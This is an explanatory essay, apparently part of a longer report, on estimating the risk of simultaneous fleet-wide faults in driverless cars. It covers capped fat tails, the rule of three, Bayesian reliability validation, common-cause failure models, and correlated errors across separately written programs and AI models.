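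The ceiling on losses may be so far above anything on record that the data look the same with or without it. *On the shadow moments of apparently infinite-mean phenomena* (Taleb and Cirillo, 2015) examines this problem, with examples including wars, which cannot kill more than the world's population, and a company's operating losses, which cannot exceed its capital. An analyst who fits a Pareto curve to such losses may get an exponent below 1 and conclude that the mean is infinite, but a quantity with a ceiling always has a finite mean.

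Their solution is to stretch the scale with a logarithm, so that the ceiling moves to infinity while small and medium losses stay almost where they were. They estimate the tail on the stretched scale, where the usual methods for fat tails work. Then they convert the result back to the original scale and calculate the mean, which is now finite. *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (2020) applies the same method to pandemics, with today's world population as the ceiling. The method requires a figure for the ceiling, which has to come from outside the accident data.

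Taleb and Cirillo's remarks on reinsurance apply particularly well to fleets. A reinsurer usually limits its loss on each contract, but if it sells many contracts that cover the same source of risk, a single event can trigger them all, and its maximum loss is the sum of their limits. Similarly, one robotaxi can kill only a few people in a crash, but a fault that every car shares could kill up to that many people per car across the whole fleet.

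A simplified calculation shows when the ceiling matters. Suppose that the smallest accident kills one person, that larger ones follow a Pareto distribution, and that any accident that would exceed the ceiling kills exactly that number instead. The average number of deaths per accident is then:

| Exponent | Ceiling of 100 | Ceiling of 20,000 | Ceiling of 1 million | No ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
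| 2 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 1.16 | 4.3 | 6.0 | 6.6 | 7.3 |
| 0.8 | 8.6 | 32 | 75 | Infinite |

*Average deaths per accident. Taleb and Cirillo prefer a smoother way of applying the ceiling, which gives somewhat different numbers.*

At an exponent of 2, large accidents are so rare that the ceiling on deaths per accident makes no difference to the average. At 1.16, an analyst who set the ceiling at 100 deaths would miss more than a quarter of the average calculated with a ceiling of 20,000, but raising the ceiling further changes the average slowly. At 0.8, the average depends mostly on the ceiling. A company whose growth raised the ceiling from 20,000 to a million would more than double its expected deaths per accident, even if its cars and software stayed the same.

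Nobody knows which row describes robotaxis, or whether any does. There have been far too few serious fleet-wide faults to estimate an exponent. *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* also warns that few real quantities follow a power law over their whole range, and that some that appear to, such as the sizes of forest fires, may have a cut-off at the top. It leaves out the claims for electrical blackouts as too poorly supported.

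Fleet losses may also not follow a smooth curve if every car runs the same software and receives updates at the same time. A fault may then affect either a few cars that meet an unusual situation or nearly all of them, with little in between. The losses would form two clusters, as in the worked example and in the two-state model that Hisakado and colleagues describe. Data on small accidents would contain almost no information about the cluster of large losses, so extrapolating from them could give an answer that was far too low or far too high. A company that releases updates to a few cars at a time would have more faults of intermediate size, and its record would be a better guide to large losses.

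Fleet losses are thus not fat-tailed in the strict mathematical sense, so an expected loss exists. But they can easily be fat-tailed in the practical sense that rare, very large losses make up much of the expected total. In the worked example, half of the expected loss comes from one year in a hundred, so accident records may not reveal it.

An engineer who can defend the ceiling and a limit on how often faults occur can compare the fleet's expected loss with that of human drivers without knowing the exponent. Suppose that no fault can kill more than 20,000 people, and that fleet-wide faults beyond those already counted in the 200 ordinary deaths occur fewer than four times a century on average. These faults then add fewer than 800 expected deaths a year (0.04 × 20,000), so the fleet has a lower expected loss than human drivers whatever the sizes of the individual faults.

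### How shared faults can change the comparison

Correlation alone cannot make a fleet's expected deaths exceed those of human drivers, but it can lead an analyst to leave deaths out of the estimate. If the yearly chance of the fault were 5%, the fleet in the worked example would have an expected loss of 1,200 deaths, more than the 1,000 that human drivers cause. In most years, however, it would cause only 200. An agency that relied on the record from those years would approve the fleet as five times as safe as human drivers, even though its expected deaths were 20% higher.

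Correlation also does more damage when the harm grows faster than the number of failures. Stalled cars are a good example, because each one that waits for a recovery crew also delays the crew's arrival at the next. Suppose a city has one crew, which takes 20 minutes per car, as in Missy Cummings's estimate. If n cars stall at once, they block the road for a combined total of

20 × (1 + 2 + … + n) = 10n(n + 1) minutes.

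One stalled car blocks the road for 20 minutes, but ten that fail together block it for a combined total of more than 18 hours. The average obstruction over many days therefore depends on the variance of the daily number of failures as well as its mean. For the fleet of 10,000 cars with a mean of 10 failures a day, the expected total is 20 hours a day if the cars fail independently, even if all of a day's failures come at the same moment. With a correlation of 0.01 between failures, it is about 186 hours. The correlation makes the expected obstruction about nine times as great without changing the expected number of stalled cars.

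Crashes that happen all at once can also cause more deaths by overwhelming hospitals. Doctors can save many badly injured people who arrive a few at a time, but not when thousands reach one city's hospitals in an afternoon. A forecast of 20,000 deaths should include these extra deaths. If it counts only people who die in the crashes themselves, the real toll will be higher.

After the event, regulators would probably ground the fleet, and people would go back to driving themselves. In the worked example, a year without the fleet means about 800 more deaths. At a 1% yearly chance, that adds only 8 deaths a year (0.01 × 800), raising the expected loss from 400 to 408. For the fault to outweigh the fleet's safety benefit at that chance, its total harm would have to be equivalent to 80,000 deaths, four times the direct toll. That seems unlikely if people can still drive and own cars, but less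 unlikely in a country where the fleet also carries food, medicines and hospital staff.

People may also consider 20,000 deaths in one day worse than the same number spread over decades, even without any further harm. Whether they are right cannot be determined from statistics. In the worked example, human drivers would be preferable only if people gave each death from the fault more than four times the weight of an ordinary one.

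## How much can a clean record show about a fleet-wide fault?

In the worked example, the fleet has a lower expected loss than human drivers as long as the yearly chance of the fault is below 4%. The most obvious evidence for a low chance is that the fault has never happened. A simple rule converts that record into an upper limit on how often a failure could occur, but the limit depends on what counts as a trial. A large fleet can collect hundreds of millions of trials in days if each mile counts as one, but it needs decades to collect even a few dozen if each year does.

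### The rule of three

Suppose a machine fails with probability p on each trial and the trials are independent. The chance of n trials without a failure is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−np), if p is small.

This chance falls to 5% when np is about 3, because e^(−3) is 0.0498. So if the true failure rate were above 3/n, a clean record would have less than a 5% chance. Statisticians call 3/n the 95% upper limit on the rate, and they call this shortcut the "rule of three". An emergency generator that has started 300 times out of 300 could still fail on as many as 1% of attempts.

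The true rate may be far below the limit. The rule also doesn't mean there is a 95% probability that the rate is below 3/n, because that probability depends on how plausible each rate was before the trials began.

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 paper by Kalra and Paddock of RAND, an American research institute, applied this reasoning to driverless cars. It started from the 2013 rate of 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars were no deadlier than human drivers, a company would need to run them for about 275 million miles without a death (3 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸)). A test fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Google's fleet, which later became Waymo, then had 55 vehicles and had driven 1.3 million miles in automated mode.

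Waymo had logged 271.3 million driverless miles by June 2026, almost equal to the RAND figure. But that figure applies only to a record without deaths, and Waymo does not say how many of its few serious crashes were fatal. One death would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles, and three would raise it to about 711 million.

The 275 million miles would show only that the cars were no worse than human drivers. If the cars were 20% less deadly, a company would need about 11 billion miles for an 80% chance of demonstrating an improvement, according to Kalra and Paddock. For a fleet half as deadly as human drivers, their formula gives about 1.1 billion miles, roughly four times Waymo's total.

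Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies could not drive enough miles to prove their cars safe before releasing them. Jones (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a contribution to a mailing list for safety engineers, objects that assuming a 100-car fleet makes the task look absurdly slow. By his arithmetic, 100,000 cars driving an hour a day could cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. He is right that a large fleet solves the mileage problem, but most of those miles would come after the public had started using the cars. A large fleet also helps much less with the problem of simultaneous faults.

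### Why a simultaneous fault needs a different trial

Kalra and Paddock treat every mile as a separate chance of a death, which is reasonable for ordinary crashes. But for a simultaneous fault, a thousand cars that each drive a mile on the same afternoon are not a thousand independent tests. Each trial is closer to a fleet-year, one year of operating the whole fleet. After six clean fleet-years, the 95% upper limit is 3/6, or 0.5 faults a year, however many miles the cars have driven.

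The difference is large for the fleet in the worked example. At the American death rate for 2025, drivers who cause 1,000 deaths a year cover about 91 billion miles. A fleet that replaced them would drive 275 million miles in little more than a day. In ten years it would drive 910 billion miles, and if the fault never occurred, the rule of three would give an upper limit of one fault per 300 billion miles. The fleet would drive that far about every three years, so the limit is about 0.3 faults a year, the same as dividing 3 by ten years. At 20,000 deaths per fault, the clean record would still be compatible with 6,000 expected deaths a year, six times as many as the human drivers cause.

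Dividing the years into smaller trials does not lower the yearly limit. If faulty updates were the main danger, an engineer might count each weekly software release as a trial. Six clean years would then include 312 trials, and the limit would be just under 1% per release. But the company would issue 52 releases in the next year, so the limit would still be 0.5 faults a year.

The CrowdStrike failure shows that a clean record from many machines can be weak evidence against a fault they all share. If all 8.5 million computers that later crashed had run the mismatched software for the five months before the bad file arrived, they would have had about 3.5 million computer-years without a crash from this cause. Treating those years as independent trials would put the upper limit on the failure rate below one per million computer-years, but a single file then crashed all the computers.

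For the worked example, the number of clean years needed depends on the probability that an assessor wants to rule out:

| Yearly chance of the fault | Chance of ten clean years | Clean years needed to rule it out at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 298 |
| 4% (break-even) | 66% | 73 |
| 10% | 35% | 28 |
| 25% | 6% | 10 |

Ten clean years are good evidence against an annual chance of 25% or more. But an assessor who began by thinking 1% and 4% equally likely would, after those ten years, give the lower figure a probability of only 58%.

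Companies can collect fleet-years faster by pooling their records. Ten fleets with separate software would produce 73 fleet-years in a little over seven years. But pooling assumes that all ten have about the same chance of a fault, and a careful company's record is weak evidence about a careless one. The pooled record would also have to include every company's failures. If any stoppage of a large part of a fleet counted as a failure, the robotaxi industry's record would already include the stoppages in Wuhan and San Francisco.

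Miles are more useful for assessing a repeating fault, although it is better to count encounters with the situation that exposes it. Waymo says its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions without incident during the San Francisco blackout. If the crossings were independent, the upper limit on the accident rate would be about one in 2,300 crossings. But they all took place in the same blackout, which was only one trial of whether the remote staff could keep up with requests from the whole fleet, and they could not.

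### The limits of testing

Aircraft engineers have faced a similar problem for decades. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked how anyone could confirm that flight software meets aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. The limit is reasonable for a whole fleet, because 1,000 aircraft that only just met it would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

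Littlewood and Strigini considered an observer who has no idea of the failure rate at the start and then watches a system run for t hours without a failure. For this observer, the chance that it runs for another s hours without one is

t / (t + s).

After 1,000 clean hours, the chance of another 1,000 is therefore only 50%. The observer would need to see a billion clean hours, or about 114,000 years, to have even odds of a billion more.

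The same formula applies to fleet-years. After ten clean years, the chance of a fault in the next year is 1/11, or about 9%, more than twice the break-even probability in the worked example. It would take 24 clean years to bring the chance down to 4%. The table gives 73 years because it requires 95% confidence that the true chance is no higher than 4%, whereas here only the average chance has to be 4%. The average is the right figure for comparing expected losses, but it depends heavily on the assumption of complete ignorance at the start.

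Testing and fixing software makes it more reliable, but each improvement takes longer than the last because the frequent faults show up early and the rare ones remain. In one military command-and-control program that Littlewood and Strigini describe, the average time between failures rose less than fourfold while the total testing time rose almost twelvefold. They also cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A test of a single machine would almost certainly miss such a fault, but a fleet of 5,000 machines running continuously would encounter it about once a year.

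A good record in service can also end abruptly. Littlewood and Strigini mention the American Bell telephone switches, which were allowed no more than three minutes out of service a year. They reportedly met this requirement until a large outage on 15 January 1990.

Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, reached a similar conclusion at NASA in the same year. They found that the standard methods would require excessive amounts of testing for life-critical software, and that models of how reliability improves during debugging do not remove the need for that testing. They also found that experiments could not establish that separately written versions of a program fail independently at the low failure rates such software requires.

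Regulators and standards bodies still find testing useful for less extreme targets. IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, highly recommends statistical testing at its strictest safety level. The standard also includes the caveat that such testing can hardly demonstrate extremely high reliability, according to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*.

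Littlewood and Strigini (2011) wrote in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that the basic message of their earlier work still held. They rejected the common claim that they had set a fixed numerical limit on what testing could show, because the limit depends on the system and the available evidence. They argued that if the evidence falls short, regulators can accept a less strict requirement for the first years of service, but should present this as a decision about acceptable risk, without stretching the technical evidence to make the system look safer than anyone can prove.

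### Starting with more than ignorance

Before an automated car drives on public roads, its company's engineers have inspected the design, tested the parts and run simulations. Bayesian inference combines this evidence with the driving record. The assessor uses the earlier evidence to give each possible failure rate a starting probability, called a prior, then raises the probabilities of the rates that best predict the record and lowers the others.

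A full prior requires an opinion about every possible failure rate. Few assessors know that much, and a curve chosen for convenience can introduce unintended assumptions. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, therefore use conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only a few beliefs, and the method finds the prior that fits them and gives the least confidence in the car.

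In their main example, the assessor is 90% confident that the car meets an engineering goal of one hundredth of the human death rate. The assessor also has to set a lower limit on the rate, since even perfect software cannot prevent every burst tyre. If the record is clean, the worst case puts the 90% exactly at the goal and the other 10% just above the human rate. The confidence that the car is at least as safe as human drivers after n clean miles is then

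θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ],

where θ is the starting confidence, ε is the goal and p is the human rate.

Going from 90% to 95% confidence that the fleet meets the goal means raising the odds from 9:1 to 19:1, slightly more than double. That takes 69 million miles without a death, a quarter of the RAND figure. An assessor who starts with 10% confidence needs 476 million miles, and one who starts with 50% needs about 273 million, nearly the same as under the rule of three.

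A single death greatly increases the mileage required. Suppose the assessor with 90% starting confidence wants to show that the death rate is at least 62% below the human rate. This takes about 186 million miles with no deaths, but Zhao and colleagues require 3.9 billion after one. The worst case is now that a safe car would be almost perfect, which makes the death much easier to explain if the car is unsafe.

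The method is only as reliable as the starting confidence, which Zhao and colleagues suggest basing partly on how often similar, carefully checked safety systems turned out to be free of dangerous faults. According to a formula in Littlewood and Strigini's 1993 paper, an assessor who starts with no knowledge and sees n out of n projects succeed should put the next one's chance of success at (n + 1)/(n + 2). Eight successes out of eight would justify 90% confidence. But the eight projects would have to be similar to the new one, and someone would have to know that each had achieved the required reliability. Few companies could provide such a record for driverless cars.

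If we apply the same calculation to a simultaneous fault in the worked example, the clean record needed depends heavily on the assessor's initial confidence. An assessor who starts out 90% confident that the fault's yearly chance is at most 1% needs about 24 clean fleet-years to become 95% confident that it is no more than 4%. An assessor who starts out 50% confident of that 1% limit needs about 96.

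### What an update does to the record

All these calculations assume that the car and its surroundings stay the same. Koopman (2025) points out in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* that any software update or change in the environment can invalidate earlier experience. Most updates probably make a car safer, but Littlewood and Strigini warned in 1993 that a bad repair can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse the system can become.

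Discarding the old record after each update would waste evidence, while keeping all of it would assume that the new version is no worse. Zhao and colleagues offer a compromise, in which the assessor states how confident they are that the new version, or the same car in a new city, is at least as safe as before. In their example, the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death, and the assessor again starts with 90% confidence that it met the goal. The new version then needs the following distance to support the same claim:

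| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further miles needed without a death |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | About 19 million |
| 80% | About 170 million |

A 1% doubt therefore requires 19 million miles. Waymo's fleet drove about 51 million miles in the second quarter of 2026. At that rate, it would cover 19 million miles in about five weeks and 170 million in about ten months. If a company with the same mileage released a major update every month and had a 1% doubt about each, it would always replace each version before it had enough evidence about it.

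An even longer clean record for the old version can eventually weaken the case for the new one. Zhao and colleagues call this the "too good to be true" case. After billions of clean miles, the assessor has to consider the possibility that the old version was extraordinarily safe and that the new one could be much less safe, even worse than human drivers. A less cautious assessor, who did not assume the worst case, would not have to reason this way.

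An update can make even more of the record irrelevant to a simultaneous fault. Ten clean fleet-years with one version of the braking software are almost no evidence about a fault introduced by the next version. They are better evidence about the company's process for writing and checking updates, if that process has stayed much the same. Repeated successful releases can justify some confidence in the next one, but the rule of three then applies to the number of releases rather than fleet-years, with the limits described earlier.

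### When one clean run makes the next more likely

Zhao and colleagues also treat miles as independent, which they acknowledge may make their method less cautious. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) removes this assumption. It models a series of software runs, which could be miles for a car or demands on a reactor's shutdown system, using two unknowns: the chance that a run fails, and the chance that it fails if the previous run failed. If the two are equal, the runs are independent. If the second is higher, failures tend to cluster, as they might when a car drives into conditions it cannot handle.

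The assessor must now also state the probability that failures cluster and the probability that one failure makes another less likely on the next run. The remaining probability is that the runs are independent. If the record is clean, the second probability hardly affects the result, but even a small probability of clustering can ruin it.

In one example, software completes 100,000 runs without a failure, and the engineering goal is a failure rate of one in 100,000. If the assessor is certain that the runs are independent, the 99% upper limit on the failure rate is 4.7 in 100,000. If the assessor allows a 0.35% chance that the runs are positively correlated, the limit rises to one in ten, which is more than 2,000 times as high.

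In the worst case, the runs are perfectly correlated, so software that passes the first run passes all the others. The 100,000 runs then amount to a single trial and do almost nothing to reduce the 0.35% doubt. Software that exactly meets the goal, by contrast, would have failed once on average by then, and would have only a 37% chance of a clean record. More clean runs make it less and less likely that the software exactly meets the goal, while the doubt remains, so beyond a certain point they lower the assessor's confidence.

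Salako and Zhao argue that passing more tests can count against the software, because a suspiciously long clean record may mean that the tests were too easy or that the equipment checking the results missed failures. A few isolated failures can help, because perfectly correlated runs would either all succeed or all fail. Confidence can then grow towards certainty, but only after much more testing.

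Confidence also does not collapse if we assume the software might have no faults, since faultless software would pass every test. Salako and Zhao make this assumption for a simple reactor protection system, starting with 70% confidence that it is perfect. They do not make it for driverless cars because the machine-learning software is too complex.

The model describes correlation between successive runs, not between thousands of cars driving at the same time, so its numbers do not apply directly to a fleet. The limit of one failure in ten runs is also a worst case, not a prediction. But the reasoning is relevant to a hidden fault that needs an outside trigger. Another billion clean miles cannot show whether a fleet has such a fault unless the trigger could have occurred during those miles.

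### Evidence that mileage lacks

Researchers can learn about the risk of disasters without waiting for them by studying close calls and minor crashes, which are far more common than deaths. A car that rarely has small accidents will probably have few large ones. This argument is good for ordinary crashes but weaker for shared faults, because a faulty update may cause no minor trouble before it causes a disaster.

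Some fleet-wide faults first appear in small incidents. The 20 stranded Cruise cars revealed a weakness that could have affected many more. But small incidents can also be misleading, as smaller outages were for Waymo before the San Francisco blackout.

Companies that test cars with a driver on board also record "disengagements", when the driver takes over from the software. Zhao and colleagues warn against using these to measure safety. Drivers sometimes take over when there is no danger, and sometimes miss a danger that passes without harm. As the software improves, drivers may also pay less attention and so intervene less often. A long decline in disengagements cannot show that the latest update continued the trend, because a forecast based on earlier versions will not change until the new version fails.

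Simulation can provide far more test miles than road driving. Waymo had simulated more than 10 billion miles by 2020, according to Zhao and colleagues, which is more than the 8.8 billion that Kalra and Paddock said a company would need to measure a human-like death rate to within 20%. Engineers can repeat a rare situation thousands of times and test a new version before any passenger uses it. But they can simulate only what they have thought to include. Littlewood and Strigini noted in 2011 that cheap computing had made very long tests practical, so the main doubts now concerned the test system and its ability to recognise a failure. A simulator with one robotaxi and a perfect connection to its staff would never reveal the queue that formed in San Francisco, but one with hundreds of robotaxis, a limited number of staff and a blackout might have revealed it quickly.

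In fault injection, engineers cause a failure on purpose and watch the response. They might cut the connection to the cloud, send the cars a corrupted map or make a sensor give false readings. Suppose a city loses its mobile network once in ten years, and a simulated fleet responds safely in 300 independent tests of such a loss. The rule of three puts the chance of a dangerous response at no more than 1%, so the yearly risk is at most about 0.1% (0.1 × 0.01). A clean operating record would take 3,000 fleet-years to support the same limit.

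That result is informative only if the engineers vary the tests, for example by changing the traffic, weather and timing. If they repeat the same scenario 300 times, the software may give the same response every time, and they will have learned little more than from one test. Fault injection also cannot show how often the network fails, or how the fleet would respond to a failure that nobody thought of. A single test file that required a specific value for the twenty-first item would have exposed CrowdStrike's mismatch, but the company never ran that test.

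Design analysis can find a danger that has never occurred. An engineer who examined the 737 MAX's flight-control software could see that one false sensor reading was enough to activate it, without waiting for that to happen on a flight. A mathematical proof can go further and show that a program will never do certain things. But Littlewood and Strigini point out that a proof can contain errors, and that it applies to a written description of the program and its surroundings. The proof does not cover anything missing from that description, such as a flooded street or a police officer directing traffic.

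These methods are useful mainly because they can justify a higher starting confidence, though none directly measures how often an unknown fault will affect a fleet. In the worked example, an assessor whose checks supported a starting confidence of 90% instead of 50% would need about 72 fewer clean fleet-years, which is more than a fleet could accumulate in its working life.

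## How do engineers estimate and reduce failures that many units share?

Nuclear plants so rarely lose all their backup equipment at once that engineers cannot estimate the chance of this by counting cases. They start from the failures of single parts, which are common enough to count, and estimate what fraction come from causes that could also disable the other parts. The nuclear, railway and process industries use the simplest version of this method, the beta-factor model.

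### Beta factors and alpha factors

Suppose a reactor's shutdown system has two channels, either of which can do the job alone, and each fails on one demand in 1,000. If the failures were independent, both would fail on one demand in a million (0.001 × 0.001). In the beta-factor model, a fraction β (beta) of each channel's failures comes from shared causes that disable every channel, and the rest affect one channel at a time. If Q is the chance that a given channel fails, the chance that both fail is

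βQ + [(1 − β)Q]².

With Q = 0.001 and β = 0.05, this comes to about 0.00005, or one failure in 20,000 demands. The system is about fifty times as likely to fail as the simple multiplication implies, even though 95% of each channel's failures are independent.

A third identical channel hardly helps, because it makes the independent part of the sum negligible but leaves the part from shared causes at 0.00005. Halving β would halve the total. Engineers therefore gain more by giving the two channels separate power supplies, or building them differently, than by adding another copy.

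Few plants have had enough joint failures to measure β themselves, so the safety standard IEC 61508 gives engineers a checklist. Rao, Castellanos-Ardila and Punnekkat describe it in *A Proposal for Enhancing IEC 61508 Methodology for the β-Factor Estimation* as 37 scored questions about eight kinds of defence, such as physical separation and staff training. The total score determines β. Experts wrote the questions with the technology of their time in mind, so the resulting β is closer to an informed opinion of a plant's precautions than to a measurement.

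The beta-factor model is crude for larger groups because it assumes that a shared cause disables either all of the parts or none. American nuclear risk assessments often use the alpha-factor model, which has a separate fraction for each number of parts that fail together. α₁ is the share of failure events that involve exactly one part, α₂ is the share that involve exactly two, and so on.

Suppose the records for groups of four generators contain 100 failure events. One generator failed in 95 of them, two failed in three, three failed in one, and all four failed in one. That makes 108 generator failures (95 + 6 + 3 + 4), of which four came from the event that disabled a whole group. If each generator fails on one demand in 1,000, the chance that a shared cause disables all four is 0.001 × 4/108, or about 0.00004. The beta-factor model treats all 13 failures from shared causes as if they had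 disabled the whole group, so its estimate would be 0.001 × 13/108, or about 0.00012, which is roughly three times as high. The difference matters in practice because only about 8% of the events in the international nuclear database disabled every redundant part.

The NRC estimates alpha factors from the operating records of American nuclear plants and updates them periodically. No robotaxi company has decades of such records, and values for pumps would be a poor guide to failures in cars.

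### Why a shock model suits a fleet

Beta and alpha factors are for systems that need only one working part. Robotaxis do not back each other up, so a city needs to know how many of them could fail together. Suppose each car in a fleet of 10,000 fails on one day in 1,000, and an analyst uses a β of 0.05 taken from a pair of pumps. The beta-factor model would predict that all 10,000 cars fail together about once in 55 years, and that failures of 300 or 3,000 cars at once almost never happen.

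A shock model is more flexible. Engineers describe events that strike from time to time, such as blackouts or faulty updates, and estimate how many units fail when one arrives. In a common version, the binomial failure rate model, each unit has the same chance p of failing in a "non-lethal" shock, independently of the others. A "lethal" shock disables every unit, whether or not it hurts anyone. The expected number of failures a year in a fleet of N units is

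N(λ + μp + ω),

where λ is the yearly rate of ordinary failures per unit, μ is the yearly number of non-lethal shocks and ω is the yearly number of lethal ones.

Suppose each of 10,000 cars stalls once a year for ordinary reasons, which is about 27 stalls a day across the fleet. The city also has two blackouts a year, and each car has a 3% chance of stalling in each one. The blackouts cause 600 stalls a year, less than 6% of the total, so they barely change the yearly average. But on each of those two days the city has more than 300 stalled cars to clear instead of about 27. The fault in the worked example is more like a lethal shock, with a rate of 0.01 a year.

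The model also divides the problem into quantities that different people can estimate. A power company knows how often blackouts occur, and a robotaxi company can use simulations to estimate what fraction of its cars would stall in one. The rate of lethal shocks is very hard to estimate, especially for shocks caused by unknown mistakes in the company's own software. But engineers can reduce the danger without knowing that rate exactly, by making shocks rarer, exposing fewer cars to each one, or making each failed car less dangerous.

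### Do different designs fail independently?

The most obvious way to keep one mistake from disabling everything is to use several designs. In N-version programming, separate teams write the same program, the versions run side by side and a vote decides the output. With only two versions, the system can still detect a disagreement. The Airbus A310 had two programs for its slats and flaps, and the system disconnected itself if their outputs stayed too far apart. Swedish State Railways ran two signalling programs around Gothenburg and turned the lights red if the results differed. But if both programs make the same mistake, their outputs match and the system doesn't detect the error.

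In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities separately wrote 27 programs from one specification. Each program had to decide from simulated radar signals whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Once a program had passed 200 random tests, the researchers ran it on a million more and compared its output with that of a trusted 28th program.

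Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1% of the tests. If the failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together on about 126 tests. In fact this happened on 1,255 tests, and eight programs failed at once on two of them.

Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers assumed they could compare the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, but this can give the wrong answer in borderline cases because computers round numbers. More than one programmer checked whether three points lay on a straight line by looking for an angle of zero, and forgot that an angle of 180 degrees also makes a line. Even the program by the most experienced real-time programmer contained several faults that other programs shared.

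Voting among different versions would still have made failures much rarer. The average program failed on about 700 of the million tests. Knight and Leveson's counts imply that if three randomly chosen programs had voted, at least two would have failed together on about 37 tests, or 95% fewer. If failures had been independent, the figure would have been about one, so an engineer who assumed independence would have underestimated the remaining risk more than thirtyfold.

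Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed how teams that never communicate can still fail together. Some inputs are harder than others, and they are hard for everyone. Let θ (theta) be the chance that a randomly chosen program fails on a particular input. Two separately written programs both fail on that input with probability θ². Over all inputs, the chance that both fail is

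(mean of θ)² + variance of θ.

The variance in difficulty is zero only if every input is equally hard. Suppose that 1% of inputs each cause a tenth of all programs to fail, and the other 99% cause no failures. The average program then fails on one input in 1,000, but two programs picked at random both fail on one in 10,000, which is 100 times as often as if their failures were independent.

Smoke and floodwater have already caused some robotaxi software to fail, and they would probably be difficult for any company's software. Two companies' robotaxis could therefore fail in the same storm even if the companies share no code or staff.

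Supporters of N-version programming criticised Knight and Leveson's experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, the two researchers complained that some of these critics had described it inaccurately. They had drawn modest conclusions in the original paper, noting that the programs solved only one problem and had at most about 1,000 lines, and that most of the programmers had little experience outside their studies. They found N-version programming less reliable than the theory promised, but did not call it useless.

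### Shared errors among AI models

About forty years later, *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems that write software, using the same specification with 23 AI models and three programming languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed the initial 200 tests. More than half of these programs then passed all of the million tests. Two or more programs failed together on 429 tests, whereas about 115 such tests would be expected if the programs failed independently.

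The excess is smaller than in the original experiment, but many of the faulty programs behaved almost identically. Ron and colleagues compared pairs of faulty programs from different companies' coding tools, and in 87 of 158 pairs both programs failed on exactly the same tests. Many of the programs calculated the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them, and these circles differ for a long, flat triangle. Changing the tool, the model or the programming language was not enough to prevent this mistake.

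Having programs vote in groups of three cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131 per million tests, which Ron and colleagues consider strong evidence that the method is useful. But one very bad program accounts for more than half of the 387. Without it, the average is about 173, so much of the benefit came from outvoting a program that an engineer might have thrown out anyway.

A larger experiment had a similar result. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models solve 224 programming problems. Voting among five solutions raised the average chance of a fully correct solution from 88% to 91%. That was 44% of the gain expected if the solutions had failed independently. The share fell below 30% when all five solutions came from one model. The choice of models mattered much more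 than the choice of programming language or the wording of the request.

AI models also share errors on other tasks. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of more than 350 models, mostly to multiple-choice questions. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. The finding about accuracy fits Eckhardt and Lee's explanation, because a good model's remaining errors are on the hard questions.

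*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) reports the same pattern among AI agents in simulated financial markets. Two highly capable models from different companies behaved more alike than two weak models from the same company. The number of suppliers can therefore be a misleading measure of diversity, a point also made in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026).

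Some of these measurements probably exaggerate the problem. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of three companies' models on 568 forecasting questions. But it defined an error as the forecast minus the outcome, so a surprising outcome makes all sensible forecasters wrong in the same direction, even if they worked separately. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (Ali, 2026) looked for groups of multiple-choice questions that 24 models tended to get right or wrong together. Apart from overall skill, the largest pattern was a preference for certain answer letters, and it depended on one small model.

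None of these experiments involved driving software, so their figures do not apply directly to robotaxis. But they make it hard to assume that cars from separate companies fail independently. The companies would have to show that independence, for example by running their software on the same difficult scenarios and comparing the failures. Engineers can also try to reduce the overlap. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) aims to control how often accurate models make errors together. A camera and a lidar sensor may fail together less often than two cameras, because darkness affects cameras far more than lidar.

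### Dividing a fleet among suppliers

Different designs can help a city even if no car contains more than one of them. Suppose four independent suppliers each provide a quarter of the fleet in the worked example. Each has a 1% yearly chance of a fault, which would now kill 5,000 people. The expected loss is

200 + 4 × (0.01 × 5,000) = 400 deaths a year,

the same as with one supplier. The worst single fault falls from 20,000 deaths to 5,000, but faults are about four times as frequent. A decade without one has a probability of 67% instead of 90%, so people would be more likely to learn about the danger from experience.

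If the suppliers are not fully independent, the beta-factor model is useful again, with each supplier as one of the parts. Suppose that a fraction β of each supplier's 1% comes from causes that affect all four, such as a fault in a map service or AI model that they all use:

| Suppliers | Expected deaths a year | Chance of any fault in a year | Chance of faults killing 20,000 in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
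| One | 400 | 1% | 1 in 100 |
| Four, independent | 400 | 3.9% | 1 in 100 million |
| Four, β = 0.05 | 400 | 3.8% | About 1 in 2,000 |
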